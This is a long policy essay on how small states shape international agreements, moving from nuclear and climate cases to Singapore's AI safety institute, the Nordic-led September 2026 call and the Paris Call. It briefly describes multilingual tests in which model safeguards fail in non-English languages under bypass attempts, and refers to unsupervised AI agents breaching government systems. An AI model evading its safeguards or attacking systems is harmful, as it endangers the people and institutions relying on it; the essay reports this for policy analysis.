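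Ireland's most likely contribution was therefore an outline that already had nearly universal support by the time the superpowers could use it. This may have brought the treaty about sooner, though nobody can say by how much. Other neutral countries helped too. Lottaz and Iwama, in *Neutral Europe and the Creation of the Nonproliferation Regime*, note that most of the negotiating took place in Switzerland, with much input from Sweden, and argue that the balance between the two blocs allowed countries outside them to contribute.

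The finished treaty suited the superpowers. According to *Fighting Proliferation*, the people who first proposed an agreement worried most about America's nuclear arrangements with its allies. NATO continued sharing weapons after 1968, with American bombs on allied soil under American control. Aiken had accepted early on that a treaty forbidding this would not pass.

### A nuclear ban without the nuclear powers

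Half a century later, Ireland joined a more ambitious campaign, to ban nuclear weapons altogether. Norway hosted the first of three conferences on the weapons' humanitarian effects in March 2013, and Mexico and Austria hosted the others. Austria then collected pledges from governments that wanted a new treaty. Austria, Ireland, Mexico, Brazil, Nigeria and South Africa persuaded the General Assembly to open negotiations, which the Costa Rican diplomat Elayne Whyte Gómez chaired. On 7 July 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty that forbids its members to make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained.

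None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations, and none has joined the treaty. In October 2016, the United States had urged its NATO allies to vote against holding the talks. Norway, which had started the series of conferences, changed government in late 2013 and later followed the United States in staying away from the negotiations.

By the autumn of 2025, more than 70 countries, over a third of the world's states, had become full members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. That is past the level at which Finnemore and Sikkink say norms can begin to tip, but most of these countries had already given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Joining changed little about what they did, and the world would probably have about as many warheads without the new treaty.

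The landmine ban went further than the nuclear ban, even though some major powers stayed out. Finnemore and Sikkink report that support grew from 60 states in May 1997 to more than 120 that December, but the United States refused to join. Britain and France, which both produced mines, switched to supporting the ban in mid-1997. Any country that gives up mines spares some civilians whatever other countries do, whereas a nuclear ban removes no warheads until a nuclear power accepts it.

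Supporters of the nuclear ban can reply that norms take a long time to spread. After the first American women's rights convention in 1848, it took more than eighty years for women's suffrage to begin spreading rapidly. There are also faint signs of the ban's influence. A few months after the vote, ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, announced that it would sell its holdings in nuclear weapons makers. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest looking for evidence of a norm in the excuses governments make, and the United States, Britain and France did feel the need to explain publicly why they would never sign. But supporters of any failed campaign could say that it needs more time, so it would help if the ban's supporters said what they expected to see by, say, 2040.

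### Vanuatu's question to the court

Vanuatu, a Pacific country of about 330,000 people, used a process that did not require the large emitters to sign anything. In 2019, law students at the University of the South Pacific proposed asking the International Court of Justice what international law requires of states on climate change. Vanuatu's government took up the idea in 2021 and recruited a core group of seventeen other countries. More than 130 countries eventually sponsored the request, and the General Assembly adopted it by consensus on 29 March 2023.

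On 23 July 2025 the judges held unanimously that states have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state that fails in this duty may have to compensate those it injures. The judges added that granting licences for fossil fuel exploration could breach it.

The General Assembly can request an opinion by majority vote, so no great power had a veto. Large emitters did not block the request, but they did not endorse the resulting opinion. At the hearings in December 2024, the United States, China and Saudi Arabia argued that the existing climate treaties already contained the relevant duties. The opinion is advisory, so the court cannot enforce it.

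Earlier opinions have had mixed effects. In 1996 the court held that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring the talks to a conclusion, which the nuclear powers have not done. In 2019 it held that Britain should give up the Chagos Islands, which Mauritius claimed. Britain at first refused, then signed a treaty in May 2025 to hand over sovereignty. But Britain gives up far less by handing over a few remote islands, and keeping the right to use the military base on them, than a large producer would by leaving its coal and oil in the ground.

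Some of the legal change would have come without Vanuatu. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave a climate opinion in May 2024 at the request of other small island states, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights published one in July 2025, and national courts were already ordering governments to cut emissions, as in the Urgenda case. But the International Court of Justice would almost certainly not have ruled in 2025 unless somebody had organised the request, so Vanuatu clearly caused that opinion. Whether the opinion will reduce emissions may depend on what national judges do with it.

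### The Christchurch Call

On 15 March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch and broadcast the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the next 24 hours. New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, wanted the large platforms to stop this from happening again, but New Zealand had little power over them.

She approached France's president, Emmanuel Macron, who was chairing the G7 that year and had already invited technology companies to Paris in May. The two leaders launched the Christchurch Call there two months after the attack. It is a set of voluntary commitments on terrorist and violent extremist content online. Seventeen countries joined at the launch, along with the European Commission and eight companies, including Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter. The United States declined, citing free speech, but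 joined in May 2021 after a change of president.

The companies made some practical changes. Facebook temporarily barred people who broke its most serious rules from livestreaming. An industry body that the platforms had founded in 2017 became an independent organisation with its own staff and set up a procedure for warning members when an attacker was livestreaming. When a gunman livestreamed a racist attack in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022, the streaming service Twitch cut him off within two minutes of the first shots, but copies still spread widely on other sites. One fast response by a company other than Facebook is only weak evidence that the Call worked.

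The companies would probably have done part of this anyway. They were under heavy public criticism, Australia had passed a criminal law on violent videos within three weeks of the attack, and the European Commission had proposed in 2018 that platforms remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order. The companies may have preferred voluntary promises to more laws. But New Zealand probably sped up the work and brought governments and companies into the same process. It had moral standing that no other country had at the time, and France hosted the meeting and provided much of the political influence.

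### Why some attempts succeed

These cases differ most clearly in whether the governments or companies that had to change already wanted something like the result. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons and barred its other members from acquiring them. The nuclear ban would require the nuclear powers to give up their weapons. The Christchurch Call asked social media companies to get better at keeping footage of massacres off their platforms, which they were already trying to do.

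In 1957, a year before his nuclear campaign, Aiken proposed that foreign forces on both sides draw back from central Europe. He represented the same country and used the same forum both times, but the Eisenhower administration was hostile to the 1957 proposal and it failed. Skill and reputation therefore cannot fully explain why his nuclear campaign succeeded when the earlier proposal did not.

A small state's leadership adds little if the great powers would have acted anyway, and almost nothing if they firmly oppose the goal. It can matter most when large states want a result but distrust each other's drafts, disagree about the terms or have other priorities. Ireland was in this situation by 1961. A small state can sometimes recognize the situation, for instance when a large state's officials object to a proposal's wording but admit that they find its aim hard to oppose, as Lodge did.

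Timing also mattered, because the United States supported the Irish resolution and joined the Christchurch Call only after a new president took office in each case. Aiken had to keep promoting his proposal for three years before the United States supported it, despite criticism from the opposition and Ireland's deputy prime minister. Two successive prime ministers protected him. A government that expects results before its next election would find it hard to do the same.

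It also helps if an agreement does some good before the most reluctant states join, as landmine bans and content rules do but a nuclear ban mostly doesn't. Vanuatu's campaign depended on a body that decides by majority and on nearly universal climate treaties that gave the judges law to apply. No comparable treaties cover frontier AI, so a similar request to the court would rest mainly on general duties not to harm other countries.

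The comparison between the two nuclear treaties is the most useful one for frontier AI. The United States and China might both welcome rules that keep the most dangerous models away from terrorists and other states, because those rules would leave their lead intact. A small state that drafts such rules could be in Ireland's position. One that asks both countries to stop developing more capable models is closer to Austria's position in 2017, unless the two countries come to fear those models themselves.

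### The campaigns nobody remembers

These four cases are well known, and campaigns usually become well known because they achieved something. Palau announced in 2011 that it would seek a climate opinion from the International Court of Justice, but the idea never reached a vote. Costa Rica circulated a draft treaty banning nuclear weapons in 1997, but negotiations did not begin for another twenty years. There must be many more such efforts, but nobody has a full list, so the success rate is unknown.

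Suppose small states lead 100 campaigns. In 20 of them the great powers are already sympathetic, and ten of those succeed. Of the other 80, two succeed. A history covering only the twelve successes would make small-state leadership look very effective, although 88 campaigns failed. If eight of the twelve successes would have happened without small states leading, their leadership made the difference in only four. A government deciding whether to start a campaign should estimate its chances from all 100 campaigns.

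Governments also have an interest in exaggerating their part in a success. *Disarmament and Non-Proliferation*, from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, claims that Ireland was the first country to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Lottaz and Iwama say it was Finland. According to the Irish Independent, Aiken was the first minister to sign at the ceremony in Moscow, but there were also ceremonies in London and Washington that day.

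## Why does Singapore invest in frontier AI safety?

Singapore has no frontier developer, but its government tests models, brings together scientists from rival countries and argues for international rules at the United Nations. This takes more staff time and money than signing statements, so Singapore is a useful case for studying why a small state might not leave the work to larger ones.

### The institute and its budget

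In 2024 the government made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University the country's AI safety institute. It works with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the technology sector. The institute develops ways to test models for data leaks, cybersecurity threats, fraud and harmful content, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Our Works* describes research on explaining how models reach their answers and on making a trained model forget something it has learned.

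The Digital Trust Centre has a S$50 million grant (about US$40 million) that began in October 2022, according to its *About Us* page. The institute's own budget and staff numbers do not seem to be public. If the grant lasts five years, it comes to S$10 million a year, or roughly £1 per resident. Britain spends about 95p per resident on its institute, but the Singaporean grant also covers other digital trust research, so Singapore probably spends less per person on AI safety. The full S$10 million a year would be about a tenth of the British budget.

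### Testing in other languages

Singapore has focused much of its AI safety work on languages other than English. Developers train and check their safeguards largely in English, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply with it in Malay. Singapore's official languages are English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil, so the government has a domestic reason to test whether safeguards work in the other three.

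GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* describes how Singapore co-leads testing in the international network of institutes and, in 2025, released a joint report with Japan on whether safeguards work in languages other than English. Institutes and officials from several countries tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Malay, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, and intellectual property, along with attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. Human reviewers and another AI model judged the answers.

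The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The AI judge's reliability also varied. An institute that relied on automated judging could therefore overestimate a model's safety in Telugu, and would need Telugu speakers to discover the mistake.

A later exercise tested AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cyberattacks. Because few people had experience testing agents, the teams focused on how to run such tests and drew few conclusions about which models were safer.

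A small state can contribute to testing AI models in different languages without Britain's budget, because it can supply speakers and local knowledge that larger institutes lack. But the models tested were open-weight, so the institutes did not need a developer's permission, and the tests show little about whether Singapore could get access to an unreleased frontier model.

### The Singapore Consensus

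On 26 April 2025 more than 100 researchers, other experts and policy officials from 11 countries, including the United States and China, met in Singapore to agree on what safety research the world needs. The government published the result in May as the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. It sorts research problems into three areas and does not rank them by importance. InfoCom's *Η «Συμφωνία της Σιγκαπούρης» θέτει τις βάσεις για κοινή στρατηγική στην ΤΝ* (2025) summarises them:

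- **Assessing risk:** measuring a model's effects, building secure ways for outsiders to audit it, and detecting dangerous behaviour early.
- **Developing trustworthy systems:** specifying what a system should do, checking that it does so, and aligning it with its developers' intentions.
- **Controlling systems after release:** monitoring them, intervening in real time, and making institutions better able to withstand the rapid spread of AI.

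If one safeguard fails, another may still work. An audit might catch a model whose training went wrong, and monitoring after release might catch a problem the audit missed.

The organisers made it easy for Chinese and American researchers to take part. They held the meeting alongside ICLR, a large machine learning conference that had already brought many of the researchers to Singapore. They also left law and policy out of the text, so participants could support it without committing their governments to anything.

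The Consensus also identifies research that rivals can share without giving up much, such as how to set risk thresholds and how to verify a developer's claims. It compares this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety. The comparison slightly overstates how easily AI developers can share safety research, because aircraft makers can share what they learn from a crash without helping each other build a better aircraft, while a better method of controlling a model may also make the model more useful.

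It is hard to tell whether the Consensus changed what anyone researches. Many of its topics were already on laboratories' agendas, and a list this broad gives a funder little reason to choose one project over another. But it did give Singapore a role it could keep. The digital development minister announced a second meeting of scientists for May 2026 (Teo 2026, *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*).

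### Guidance for AI agents

IMDA released its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. Haylock (2026) explains in *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* that agents create risks that chatbots mostly do not, because agents can change a customer database or make a payment. IMDA's framework advises organisations to assess and limit the risks before they deploy an agent, make particular people accountable for it, use technical controls, and help users act responsibly. An agent needs tighter limits if it handles sensitive data or does work where mistakes have serious consequences.

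The framework identified the right kind of problem six months before the Hugging Face break-in, but it is voluntary guidance, and Singapore has no authority over how OpenAI runs its tests in the United States. It may still help a Singaporean bank stop its own agent from doing something similar.

### A convention instead of a halt

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026 that it was "too late to call for a halt". He blamed the rivalry between the superpowers and the money companies stand to make from frontier models (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He warned of loss of control over autonomous systems, rogue actors making biological or other weapons, and political and economic disruption.

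He suggested that states explore a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. In such a convention, governments first agree on principles and set up a permanent forum, then negotiate specific duties in later agreements. This lets hesitant governments join before they know exactly what they will have to do, but it can also delay the difficult negotiations over those duties. The ozone convention of 1985 led to binding limits on ozone-destroying chemicals two years later. The climate convention of 1992 led to the Kyoto Protocol after five years, and the United States never ratified it.

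Balakrishnan also said the world might need an institution for AI with some of the functions of the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Inspection would be much harder to agree on than standards. At a conference in Singapore on 13 October, the White House's national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, rejected handing cybersecurity over to "international institutions or global governance frameworks", The Straits Times reports. Balakrishnan had called a convention an idea to explore and had not put forward a draft, so Singapore has risked little on it so far.

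He thought it was too late for a halt, but he also had other objections to one. The day before his speech, he told an audience at the Asia Society in New York that he was "not a believer in putting a halt to AI development", according to IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks*. He compared AI to a fast car that needs good brakes and traffic rules, but said that anyone who claims to have absolute control of an AI's kill switch is fooling people. If he is right, nobody yet knows how to build the safeguards he wants, which is the usual argument for slowing development until somebody does.

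In a speech on 15 October, Balakrishnan said that the rules governing technology should not be left to a few powerful states and large technology companies, and that small and developing countries had to be part of any consensus (Chee (2026), *Rules governing tech can’t be monopolised by a handful of powerful states*). He called for a "new compact" between governments, companies and the wider international community. Some technology companies are now worth more than some UN members, and he compared their power with that of the British and Dutch East India Companies, which had armies and negotiated treaties, though he hoped today's companies were not the same. The comparison is especially relevant to Singapore because the British company founded the modern city as a trading port.

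### Reporting incidents and near misses

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed a more modest step, a pilot for reporting AI incidents, at an online meeting of leaders on 28 October 2026. Finland and Norway hosted the meeting as a follow-up to the September 2026 call. Interested countries would first agree on categories of AI incident and what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. They would consider a wider system only if the pilot worked. Taking part would be voluntary, according to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*.

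Wong wanted the pilot to include near misses reported by governments and businesses that use frontier models. Most knowledge about the models' safety now comes from their developers, and existing rules may not require anyone to report a failure that harms nobody. If twenty countries each saw three similar near misses a year, three cases could look like bad luck to each country, but all sixty would probably show a pattern. This would only work if the countries had recorded the cases in the same way, so they need to agree on categories first.

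His model was aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. But in aviation, the law requires governments to investigate serious accidents and make airlines report certain incidents. A company in a voluntary AI scheme might not report a near miss that would worry its customers.

Users also cannot report what they have not noticed, as the Medicare intrusion showed. On 6 October Singapore's government said its agencies had received no reports of attacks by unsupervised AI agents. This is only mildly reassuring, because the lack of reports in Australia in July did not mean that no intrusion had occurred. The pilot therefore needs developers to report as well.

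### Dependence on international rules

Singaporean officials have given several reasons for investing in frontier AI safety, and the reasons tend to suit the audience. They talk about small states at the United Nations and about trade at business conferences. Their statements have to be checked against what Singapore does and where it spends money.

A small state can rarely make a larger one keep a promise, so it gains from rules and institutions that protect everyone. Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan called Singapore "a tiny city state" when he spoke at the Security Council in September 2025. He warned that an AI incident could cause a misunderstanding between states and even lead to war (Balakrishnan, 2025, *Statement by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan*). Such a war could badly hurt a small trading country that had no part in starting it.

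This explanation fits Singapore's habit of leading international negotiations, which is older than its AI policy. Asia News Network's *Weakening of UN would be dire for small states like Singapore* notes that one Singaporean, Rena Lee, presided over the High Seas Treaty negotiations, and that another, Burhan Gafoor, chaired UN cybersecurity talks that reached consensus among the major powers. In the October speech, Balakrishnan cited the cybersecurity talks as proof that agreement was still possible. A government with diplomats this experienced can enter talks on AI more easily than one that has to train them first.

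Singapore's dependence on rules explains the speeches and the proposed convention better than it explains the institute. Singapore could have argued for a treaty without its own testing programme, though the programme probably makes other governments take its diplomats more seriously.

### Commercial gain

Tan Kiat How, a minister of state who works on digital policy, gave the commercial reason on 24 September 2026. He said Singapore became a financial centre because companies and investors could operate there with confidence, not because it had the largest domestic market. He wanted Singapore to offer the same confidence to companies using AI. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) quotes him as saying that questions such as who authorised an AI agent's purchase, and who is responsible if it goes wrong, "are becoming requirements for commerce".

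The Digital Trust Centre, which hosts the institute, similarly lists strengthening Singapore's status as a "trusted hub in the digital economy" among its aims. In 2025 the government also began a pilot that paired companies offering to test AI with companies using it, partly to build a market for such testing.

The spending also leans towards research and adoption. The Nation's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026) and Lianhe Zaobao's *OpenAI支持透明通报AI安全事故 具体时限由各国制定* give the two largest sums below.

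| Commitment | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Public AI research to 2030 | More than S$1 billion | Several priorities, including responsible AI |
| OpenAI's pledge of May 2026 | More than S$300 million | Mainly AI adoption, through a laboratory with over 200 staff |
| Digital Trust Centre from October 2022 | S$50 million | Research on digital trust, including AI safety |

The sums cover different periods, OpenAI's is not public money, and part of the S$1 billion will go to safety. Still, they don't look like the budget of a government that cares mostly about frontier risks. Companies will also be able to deduct 400 percent of their AI spending, up to S$50,000 of it a year, from their taxable income in 2027 and 2028.

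Anthropic opened an office in Singapore on 14 October 2026. One of its managers said that the government's years of testing models had helped make the country one of Anthropic's strongest markets. The claim is plausible, though a visiting company is likely to flatter its hosts. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* also reports that GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, led a US$30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026. A halt to frontier development could cost the fund a lot of money. There is no public sign that the investment influenced Balakrishnan's position, or that GIC asked Anthropic for safety commitments in return.

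Commercial gain would explain why Singapore doesn't free ride on other countries' safety tests. A reputation as a trusted place to do business benefits mainly Singapore, so the government has a reason to pay for tests even if other countries contribute nothing. Few small states can copy this, because a company that wants one regional office will choose one country, and the second or third to present itself as a trusted hub will get less for its money.

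### Staying useful to Washington and Beijing

Singapore depends on both the United States and China for trade and technology, so it might do safety work partly to keep good relations with both. The Singapore Consensus fits this explanation well because it gave researchers from both countries a place to meet. Singapore has also worked with NIST, the American standards agency, to map its AI testing framework onto NIST's, and Tan gave his September speech at a forum meant to strengthen ties with China.

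No official seems to have named this as a reason for setting up the institute, and a government with this motive would be unlikely to say so. Balakrishnan came closest at the Asia Society, where he said the priority for Singapore and its neighbours was to gain access to technology and keep supply chains open. Singapore's preference for technical work and its opposition to a halt both help with that, because neither requires the United States or China to give up anything important.

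But Singapore joined the September 2026 call, which neither power had signed. If its main aim were to avoid offence, it could have stayed out. Still, this departure from neutrality carried little diplomatic risk, so it is only weak evidence against this explanation.

The Business Times opinion article *Pacing AI development is possible. How can Singapore contribute to this?* proposes a more ambitious role for Singapore, as a meeting place and testbed for ways to verify an agreement on slowing AI development. The United States and China would not welcome each other's inspectors in their data centres, so both might need equipment and methods that a third country had tested. Neither government appears to have asked Singapore to take on this role.

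Commercial gain best explains where Singapore spends its money, while the country's dependence on international rules best explains its diplomacy. Its wish to stay useful to both the United States and China mostly explains why the work is technical, voluntary and open to everyone. These three motives are hard to separate because they have rarely conflicted. A clearer test would be whether Singapore kept a proposed safety rule after a developer threatened to cancel an investment over it.

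### Has anyone changed what they do?

The obvious criticism is that Singapore mostly advises. Companies can ignore most of its advice without being fined. Its guidance on agents and its starter kit for testing applications, which GovInsider describes in *Singapore releases starter kit with key insights on GenAI implementation*, are both voluntary. Schwab and colleagues found only three binding instruments in Singapore.

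Defenders can reply that good tests have to come before binding rules. A law requiring models to be safe in Malay would mean little if nobody could measure whether they were. Developers might also quietly fix weaknesses revealed by a joint test. But if they did, somebody should be able to find at least one example, and there seems to be no public case of a developer retraining or withholding a model because of a Singaporean test.

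The best evidence of influence on developers concerns incident reports. On 13 October 2026 the coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, said that Singapore and other countries had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and others to tell governments immediately when something goes wrong. He said the companies were cooperative but called the talks "a work in progress", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack* (2026).

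Two days later OpenAI promised to alert affected organisations in Singapore as soon as it was confident that an incident had occurred, but it set no deadline. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane described this as what the company was already doing and acknowledged that it had told Australia too slowly. If OpenAI did change its practice, it was probably more because of the Medicare breach than because of Singapore's request. Since OpenAI will wait until it is confident, it could also be as slow to alert Singapore as it was to alert Australia.

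The same week, Anthropic signed an agreement with Singapore's government covering technical exchanges on evaluation, testing standards and incident response. The agreement does not give Singapore early access to unreleased models, Anthropic's regional policy head confirmed to The Business Times (*Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*). The United States and Britain have arrangements to test models before release. Despite two years of work and a large investment by its wealth fund, Singapore still cannot count on finding a flaw before a model's public release.

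Singapore has had more visible influence on other governments. Teo says it led Southeast Asian states in writing a shared guide on AI governance and then extending it to generative AI. Those states are now working on common safety benchmarks. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited the institute as a model when he urged every country to build a minimum of safety infrastructure. The regional guide is voluntary too, and Gill's praise does not mean any country has followed Singapore's example.

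Singapore could most easily go further on incident reporting. Lehane said that OpenAI was waiting to see whether the government would set a deadline. Earlier in October, OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would welcome laws requiring them to report breaches by their agents, according to CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing*. A duty to report within, say, 72 hours would burden developers much less than safety tests, so Singapore could probably impose one without driving them away, even with a market of only six million people.

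## What have small states changed in international talks on AI?

Finland and Norway wrote the September 2026 call that Singapore signed, so they decided what everyone else would be asked to support. A small state can get similar influence by chairing a negotiation or drafting its text. It is often hard to tell how much this influence mattered, because larger states may have settled the main points before drafting began.

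### How the call began

In early September 2026, several people who build frontier models said publicly that they feared them. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance at more than 10 percent. Over 1,000 AI workers in the United States signed an appeal to slow down, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also issued warnings.

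Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said in an interview published on 16 September that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had announced that they were losing control of their products (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). He was already in close contact with foreign colleagues about a political response. On 21 September he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the call at the United Nations in New York.

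The comparison with arms companies is slightly misleading for Norway. The Norwegian government licenses domestic arms makers and can stop their exports, but it has no such power over American AI companies, so it can only intervene through other governments.

Stubb gave his reasons in the launch announcement (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026), saying that countries could compete over AI, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperating was the right choice. In the same announcement, Støre said that the most advanced models should develop only at a pace that lets people keep control of them.

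The organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Stubb said neither he nor Støre took a doomsday view, but he was worried about AI-assisted biological weapons, cyberattacks by AI agents and lethal autonomous systems. Leaving out a pause probably made it easier for Singapore to sign, since its foreign minister opposes a halt.

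### What the signatories asked for

The signatories want companies to develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks. But a company can drop a test it has imposed on itself when the test becomes inconvenient. Only a government can compel companies to test, and none of the signatories promised to do so.

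They call on governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Moldova and Kenya have a clear interest in such access, because neither could easily test a frontier model alone.

Finally, they ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. Anews reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA inspectors can enter nuclear sites because states have signed agreements allowing it, but the call does not mention who would give inspectors access to data centres.

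Stubb also preferred a body like the IAEA, inside the UN, but he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because it involved the UN. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* took this as a reference to Donald Trump's dislike of the UN. If so, the United States influenced the proposal even though it did not sign it.

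Eight of the signatory countries belong to the European Union, whose AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. These governments were mostly asking the rest of the world to adopt something like their own law. Norway had less domestic policy in place. Its government was still working on an AI safety strategy on 12 October, three weeks after the launch, according to *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026).

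### Who signed and who did not

Early reports disagreed about the number of signatories. InfoCom and DCNews, both relaying Politico, wrote that 22 countries had signed. The list published by Finland's president on 21 September has 22 names but covers 20 countries, because two of the names are Finnish (Stubb and the prime minister, Petteri Orpo) and one is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission.

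Ten of the 20 countries are small states: Bahrain, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Norway and Singapore. The United Arab Emirates is close to the limit for a small state. The other nine are Australia, Canada, Germany, Kazakhstan, Kenya, the Netherlands, South Africa, Spain and Türkiye. Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the Emirates are in Asia, although The Straits Times called Singapore the only Asian country involved.

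The United States, China, Britain, France, Italy and Poland did not sign the call at its launch, and neither did most small states. Sweden was the only Nordic country not on the list, and Lithuania the only Baltic one. Austria and Costa Rica, which have led talks on autonomous weapons, were also absent, as was New Zealand. The organisers left the call open to other leaders.

Some governments whose names are missing may have objected to the text, but others may not have had time to consider it. If Støre began contacting colleagues only after the warnings of 8 September, he and Stubb had less than two weeks to gather support.

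### Does a text without enforcement matter?

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the leaders' call is not binding. It does not create a UN agency, set up a global testing regime or specify which capabilities would trigger a meeting of states. Governments would have to negotiate all of that later.

In Norway, AI researchers disagreed about the specific risks and the pace of development, Anews reports. Urke's article also quotes a worry that it is hard to know how much to regulate a technology. Neither is an objection to the call itself. In Germany, Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, raised a stronger objection. He told cash.ch that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking,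 and thinks the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the irresponsible behaviour.

Spielkamp is right that enforcement would be faster than a treaty. But Norway cannot prosecute an American executive for something that happened in California, and it has no vote in the EU. His advice is more useful to Finland or Estonia, which can press the European Commission to use its powers. They can do this while supporting a new institution, so calling for one does harm only if it takes officials away from enforcement or makes voters think governments have dealt with the problem.

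Supporters of such declarations usually reply that they make later laws easier to pass. There is some evidence for this in AI policy. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks. In 2025 California required the largest frontier developers by law to publish one. Several companies already had a framework by then, which made the requirement easier for them to meet and probably harder to oppose. But California might well have passed its law without the Seoul promises, and it has powers over developers that Norway lacks.

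The September call is less specific than the Seoul promises. It is easy to check whether a developer has published a framework, but hard to tell whether governments have "explored" an institution. The call's request for shared incident reports is easier to check. Finland and Norway held an online meeting of leaders on 28 October to follow up on the call, and Singapore proposed its voluntary reporting pilot there. If several signatories exchange reports in the next year or two, the call will have had a practical result.

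### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, twelve days after the follow-up meeting, French president Emmanuel Macron held a video meeting with about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers. The Élysée published the resulting *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) the same day. Two weeks earlier, France had not been among the known supporters of the Nordic initiative, and it had not signed in September.

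The six countries that signed were France, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Bahrain. Seven companies took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

| | September call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 21 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| Countries at launch | 20, plus the European Commission | 6 |
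| Companies | None | 7 |
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluation | Independent evaluation, with non-sensitive results made public |
| Incidents | Shared reports of serious incidents | Common reporting standards and early warnings |
| If a model becomes dangerous | States meet when models cross capability thresholds | Developers have ways to shut models down |

The Paris Call is also more positive about AI than the September call, which soon turns to serious risks. The Paris text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), begins with AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". Published summaries mention independent evaluation, incident reporting and developers' responsibilities, but no new UN institution.

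The main gain over the September call, in which Støre and Stubb told developers what to do, was that some of the developers signed a promise in Paris to do it. A government can now remind OpenAI of its signature if the company refuses to give evaluators access. But Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA thinks the text lacks means of enforcement. According to Libnanews, the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, so a company can say that it is still working on its promises.

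### Did the September call lead to the Paris Call?

The list of signatories seems to suggest that it did. Apart from France, all the countries that signed in Paris had signed in September. Leaders of eight other countries attended Macron's meeting, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48. Five of those countries (Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Bahrain) signed both times, and the other three (Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone) did not sign either time.

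By signing the September call, those five governments may have committed themselves to a position that made the Paris text easy to accept. Or they may already have been inclined to sign appeals about AI safety, in which case they would have signed in Paris anyway. The second explanation is at least as plausible, because it also explains why they signed in September.

France had its own reasons to act, and it did not need Finland or Norway to show it how to organise a joint appeal. In 2018 it started the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which governments and companies could both sign, and it launched the Christchurch Call with New Zealand. It also hosted the AI summit of February 2025 and held the G7 presidency in 2026. The French government could see the incidents and warnings of that summer as well as the Norwegian government could.

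On the other hand, Støre had said in September that he wanted the G7 and Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to take up the subject. Seven weeks later the country chairing the G7 organised an appeal with similar demands. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, took part and planned to put AI at the forefront of the G20 presidency. This is what we would expect if Støre's call had worked. But Britain held the first AI safety summit and runs one of the best-equipped testing institutes, so it might easily have chosen the same priority without it.

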